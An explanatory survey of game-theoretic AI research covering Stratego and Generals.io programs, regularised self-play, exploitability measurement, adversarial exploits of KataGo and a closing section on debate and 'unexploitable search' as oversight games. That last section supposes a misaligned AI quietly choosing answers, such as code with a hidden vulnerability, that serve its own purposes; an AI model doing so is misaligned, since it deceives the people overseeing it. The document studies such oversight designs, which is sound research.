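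*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego better than the best humans. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. He knew the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training took 16 graphics processors for a week and four more for four days, and cost less than $8,000. DeepMind's DeepNash, the leading Stratego program of 2022, cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million to train and lost to most of the top players it met at the 2023 world championship.

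Generals.io is a real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for seven days on four graphics processors. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

An equilibrium player should score about 50% or more in Stratego. Niemeijer scored 15% against Ataraxos, which is evidence that his play was exploitable. The series sets no upper limit on how much a better opponent could win from Ataraxos.

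### Replacing exact steps with networks

Neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, approximates fictitious play with two neural networks. One learns an approximate best response to the opponent's average play by trial and error. The other approximates the player's own average play by learning to imitate a stored sample of the first network's past moves. Robinson's convergence theorem does not apply to this method because it assumes exact best responses and exact averages.

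Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, are the double oracle algorithm with trained best responses. Each strategy on a player's list is a neural network. The algorithm plays the listed networks against each other to estimate the payoff table, solves the table, and trains a new network against the resulting mixture. With 1,000 games per table entry, an estimated payoff is typically off by up to 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

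PSRO can't rely on the double oracle algorithm's stopping test, because a training run that finds no improvement may have missed one that exists. Each round is also an entire learning problem, and long chains of best responses can still make the number of rounds huge.

Regularised self-play needs only one network, which plays both sides. Without regularisation, the network tends to chase its own best responses in circles, as players do in rock-paper-scissors. The remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, called the magnet, which often gives all moves equal probability. In magnetic mirror descent, a 2023 method by Samuel Sokota and colleagues, the new probability of move a is proportional to

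[e^(q(a)) · ρ(a)^α · π(a)^β]^(1/(α+β)).

Here q(a) is the estimated value of move a, ρ is the magnet and π is the current strategy. The number α sets the strength of the pull toward ρ, and a larger β makes the steps smaller. With α = 0, this is the Hedge update with learning rate 1/β.

Suppose both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 50%, 25% and 25%, so the three actions earn 1/2, 5/8 and 3/8 on average. With β = 1 and no magnet, one update changes the probabilities to about 50%, 28% and 22%. Adding a uniform magnet with α = 1 changes the result to about 41%, 31% and 27%, which is much closer to equilibrium.

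The magnet helps here because it is the equilibrium, but in other games it pulls the players away from equilibrium. In a matrix game with N actions per player and a uniform magnet, the penalty is at most α ln N for any strategy. When the regularised game is in equilibrium, neither player can therefore gain more than α ln N in the original game, so the duality gap is at most 2α ln N. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 with 4.3 trillion actions requires α to be below about 0.0009.

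Programs therefore weaken the pull during training. In Ataraxos, α falls from 0.05 to about 0.002, and the steps also shrink. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull too quickly, the network improved fast at first, but its play lost variety and often became easy to exploit.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) proves a different bound, which depends on how close the magnet already is to equilibrium. If the magnet has a gap of ε, the regularised equilibrium has a gap of at most ε + R√(4ε/α), where R is the largest payoff. With R = 1 and α = 0.05, a magnet with a gap of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.90. The magnet's gap must be about 0.00003 to bring the bound down to 0.05.

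Fan and Farina (2026) recall in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that, without neural networks, self-play with regularised policy-gradient methods, which shift probability towards moves that did well, is guaranteed to reach an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. But Stratego has an astronomical number of states. Changing a network's play in one position also affects its play in others, and the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting errors.

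### Exact measurements in mid-sized games

Some games are large enough to be a fair test of networks but small enough to compute exact best responses. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote fast programs that compute the exact gap in five of them. One is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex, each in two versions where players can't see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to take an occupied cell loses the turn.

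Researchers trained seven algorithms with 50 settings each per game, then reran the five best settings with new random seeds. This took 7,000 runs and 345,000 processor-hours. None of neural fictitious self-play, PSRO and a neural version of CFR outperformed three generic policy-gradient methods. These three included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method from 2017 that limits how far each update can change the strategy.

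The table compares some of the networks with solvers that store every information set. Exploitability here is half the duality gap on a payoff scale from −1 to 1, which equals the full gap on a scale from 0 to 1. An exploitability of 0.20 means that a best-responding opponent who plays each side half the time wins 60% of games if there are no draws.

| Game | Information sets | Discounted CFR, 512 rounds | Fictitious play, 512 rounds | PSRO, best tenth of settings | Magnetic mirror descent, estimate |
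|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6 million | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.79 or less | 0.14 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23 million | 0.0004 | 0.29 | 0.80 or less | – |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27 million | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.75 or less | 0.20 |

Magnetic mirror descent did about as well as exact fictitious play, but its exploitability was hundreds of times that of discounted CFR, which gives early regrets less weight. The solvers used much more computation, because each of their rounds covers the whole game. The networks trained for 10 million steps, fewer than one per information set in abrupt Dark Hex, so they had to act in many situations that had not come up in training.

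Earlier studies usually found PPO weak in such games. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that those studies used too little regularisation. Average results were best when the bonus for spreading probability over moves had a weight of 0.05 to 0.2, while popular software libraries use 0 to 0.01.

Rudolph and colleagues expected the policy-gradient methods to perform best, and they ask readers to scrutinise how they tuned the other methods. They tested only one version each of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, which have dozens of variants, and four of their five games are similar. Longer training might also change the ranking.

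### Improving the magnet and the estimates

A magnet that pulls a network towards playing all actions equally often works badly when most actions are useless. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a player must walk across a grid to the square for rock, paper or scissors, and forfeits if time runs out. Early in training, the magnet pulls the network towards random walking, which nearly always ends in a forfeit. Once the pull is weak enough for the network to reach the squares, it is too weak to keep the network mixing between them, and play settles near a single choice.

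One method uses a slowly moving average of the network's own weights as the magnet, the strategy towards which training pulls the network. As the network learns to avoid forfeits, the magnet stops pulling towards them. This method converged within 2 million steps, while one version with a magnet that gave every move equal probability learned nothing for about 7 million. In games where forfeiting was a possible move, the averaged network had the lowest exploitability. In the ordinary version of the game, all the methods did about equally well.

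Fan and Farina improve the estimates of how good each move was. If a player in matching pennies chooses heads and the opponent, without seeing the choice, plays heads or tails with equal probability, heads is worth 0 on average. The standard estimator scores it +1 or −1, depending on what the opponent happened to play. This noise remains even if the network's values are exact, because equilibrium players keep randomizing. The new estimator averages over the moves that later players might make. In mid-sized games, their program's exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of tuned alternatives, though a 15% cut would only lower an exploitability of 0.20 to 0.17. The program also won on average against Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit hold'em.

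### What a trained opponent can measure

In larger games, researchers can hold one program fixed and train another to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues combined this idea with search in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). The program they train has access to the fixed program's move probabilities, so it can infer which hidden cards its opponent is likely to hold and search for moves that do well against those cards.

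A perfect best response wins at least as much as the exploiter, so the exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on the gap. In small games the bound was fairly tight, with neural exploiters finding between 86% and 97% of the true gap in Leduc poker and liar's dice. In a simplified hold'em game with 4 × 10¹³ information sets, the exploiter found 99% of the gap for a player who moves at random, but only 69% for one who always calls.

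An exploiter's failure to beat a strategy is only weak evidence that the strategy is hard to exploit. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against their own implementation of the chess program AlphaZero. The exploiters beat an early version but not the later ones. The researchers suspect that the exploiters never won a game against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from, which could happen even if those versions had weaknesses.

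Matches between programs can understate the gap even more. Against a weak network in Leduc poker, a nearly perfect strategy from a CFR solver won only about 30% of what a best response would have won. An equilibrium strategy limits its player's worst-case loss and isn't designed to exploit the opponent's mistakes.

Trained exploiters still expose large weaknesses in neural-network methods. In one two-player comparison, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a PPO exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every method tested, and 94% against league training, which trains a population of networks against one another.

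The method of Timbers and colleagues is slow. It took 150 seconds to measure a strategy for Leduc poker, while the exact calculation took 30 microseconds. It also needs a list of everything the opponent might be hiding, so it can't be used for Stratego.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go has no hidden information, and the program KataGo plays it far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. If it does equally well with either colour, KataGo's duality gap is at least 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible.

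The adversary beats KataGo without playing good Go, by luring it into building a large ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the strategy and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-built ring positions, alternating between training new adversaries and training KataGo against them, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. The second defence resembles PSRO, with each adversary as a new best response, but several rounds of it didn't remove the weakness.

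Timbers and colleagues had found another weakness in their own AlphaZero for Go. Their exploiter steered games towards final positions that the network wrongly scored as wins for AlphaZero, so AlphaZero ended the game in a losing position. AlphaZero lost however many moves it searched, although the exploiter needed more training when AlphaZero searched more.

### A certificate for solvers that keep tables

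A solver's result can sometimes be certified without testing it against an opponent. In a zero-sum game, adding up a CFR solver's positive regret totals and dividing by the number of rounds gives an upper bound on the duality gap.

*When Are We Near Nash?* (Li and Huang, 2026) extended such certificates in October to games that aren't zero-sum and to more than two players. With two players, a player's largest gain from deviating equals that player's average regret plus a correction, which is the player's average payoff during the rounds minus their payoff when both players use their average strategies. In a zero-sum game the two corrections sum to zero, so the players' combined gain depends only on their regrets.

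Their tests cover two-player Leduc poker with ties that refund only part of the stakes, and one three-player version. They ran 16 solvers on each two-player game and used the certificate to pick the best result. In 57 of the first 64 games, the chosen strategies were within 0.00001 of equilibrium, and the certificate's bound was typically about 1.4 times the true gap.

Computing the certificate requires a regret total for every information set and a pass over every ending of the game. A method that trains a network to guide a tabular solver could still compute it, but a method that replaces the tables with a network, as in Stratego, has no exact regret totals to add up.

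### Strong play and worst-case guarantees

Practitioners point out that these programs win. Rudolph and colleagues argue that in complex games even a low but positive exploitability tends to be enough to beat opponents reliably. They also consider tiny games a poor test, because those games reward precise probabilities in a few recurring situations, whereas a large game requires sensible play in a vast number of new ones. In the hard games behind the theoretical lower bounds, action names carry no information, but positions in Stratego or Go resemble each other, and networks use this similarity.

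Theorists reply that no theorem bounds how far a program like Ataraxos is from equilibrium. The hardness results for succinct games also apply to neural networks, because training is an algorithm. Go offers a practical reason for caution, since people had played superhuman programs for years before an adversary found their weakness involving ring-shaped groups of stones.

How much the missing guarantee matters depends on the opponent. Niemeijer had 20 games in which to adapt, but an adversary can train against a fixed copy of a program for millions of games. Anyone who releases a program for download has to expect such an adversary, so its match record is weak evidence that it is hard to exploit.

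Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a strategy's weaknesses are to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as one that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find an exploit, which would distinguish the two programs.

### Zero-sum games in AI alignment

Some proposals for supervising advanced AI are also zero-sum games with enormous action sets. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. In prover-estimator debate, a 2025 variant, one system breaks a problem into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The known proof that a suitable estimator exists uses an exponential-time algorithm. The UK AI Security Institute says in its list of open problems, *Computational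 Complexity Theory*, that exponential time is likely necessary. It asks for a proof or a counterexample, and for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time algorithm would be enough.

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) addresses tasks with many good answers, where a misaligned AI could choose one that quietly serves its own purposes, such as code with a hidden vulnerability. It proposes a game in which Bob secretly chooses a test for bad outputs and Alice then writes an answer. Bob wins only if his test flags Alice's answer and he can write another that passes the test and scores about as well. With unlimited computation, Alice's equilibrium strategy is to choose each high-scoring answer with equal probability.

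To make the game easier to solve, they limit Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe. They hope that a prompt length proportional to the logarithm of the answer length would be enough. With 1,000-token answers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten-token prompts give Bob about 10⁴⁷ tests. That is far fewer than the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible answers, but still far too many to list.

One commenter objected that Bob could reverse a test for harm so that it flags harmless answers, and so push a well-behaved Alice into being harmful half the time. The reply was that Bob does better with narrow tests than with broad ones like this, and that an answer can't easily serve many harmful aims at once without scoring visibly worse. Pfau and Irving say it is unclear whether the game still works when the players have limited computation.
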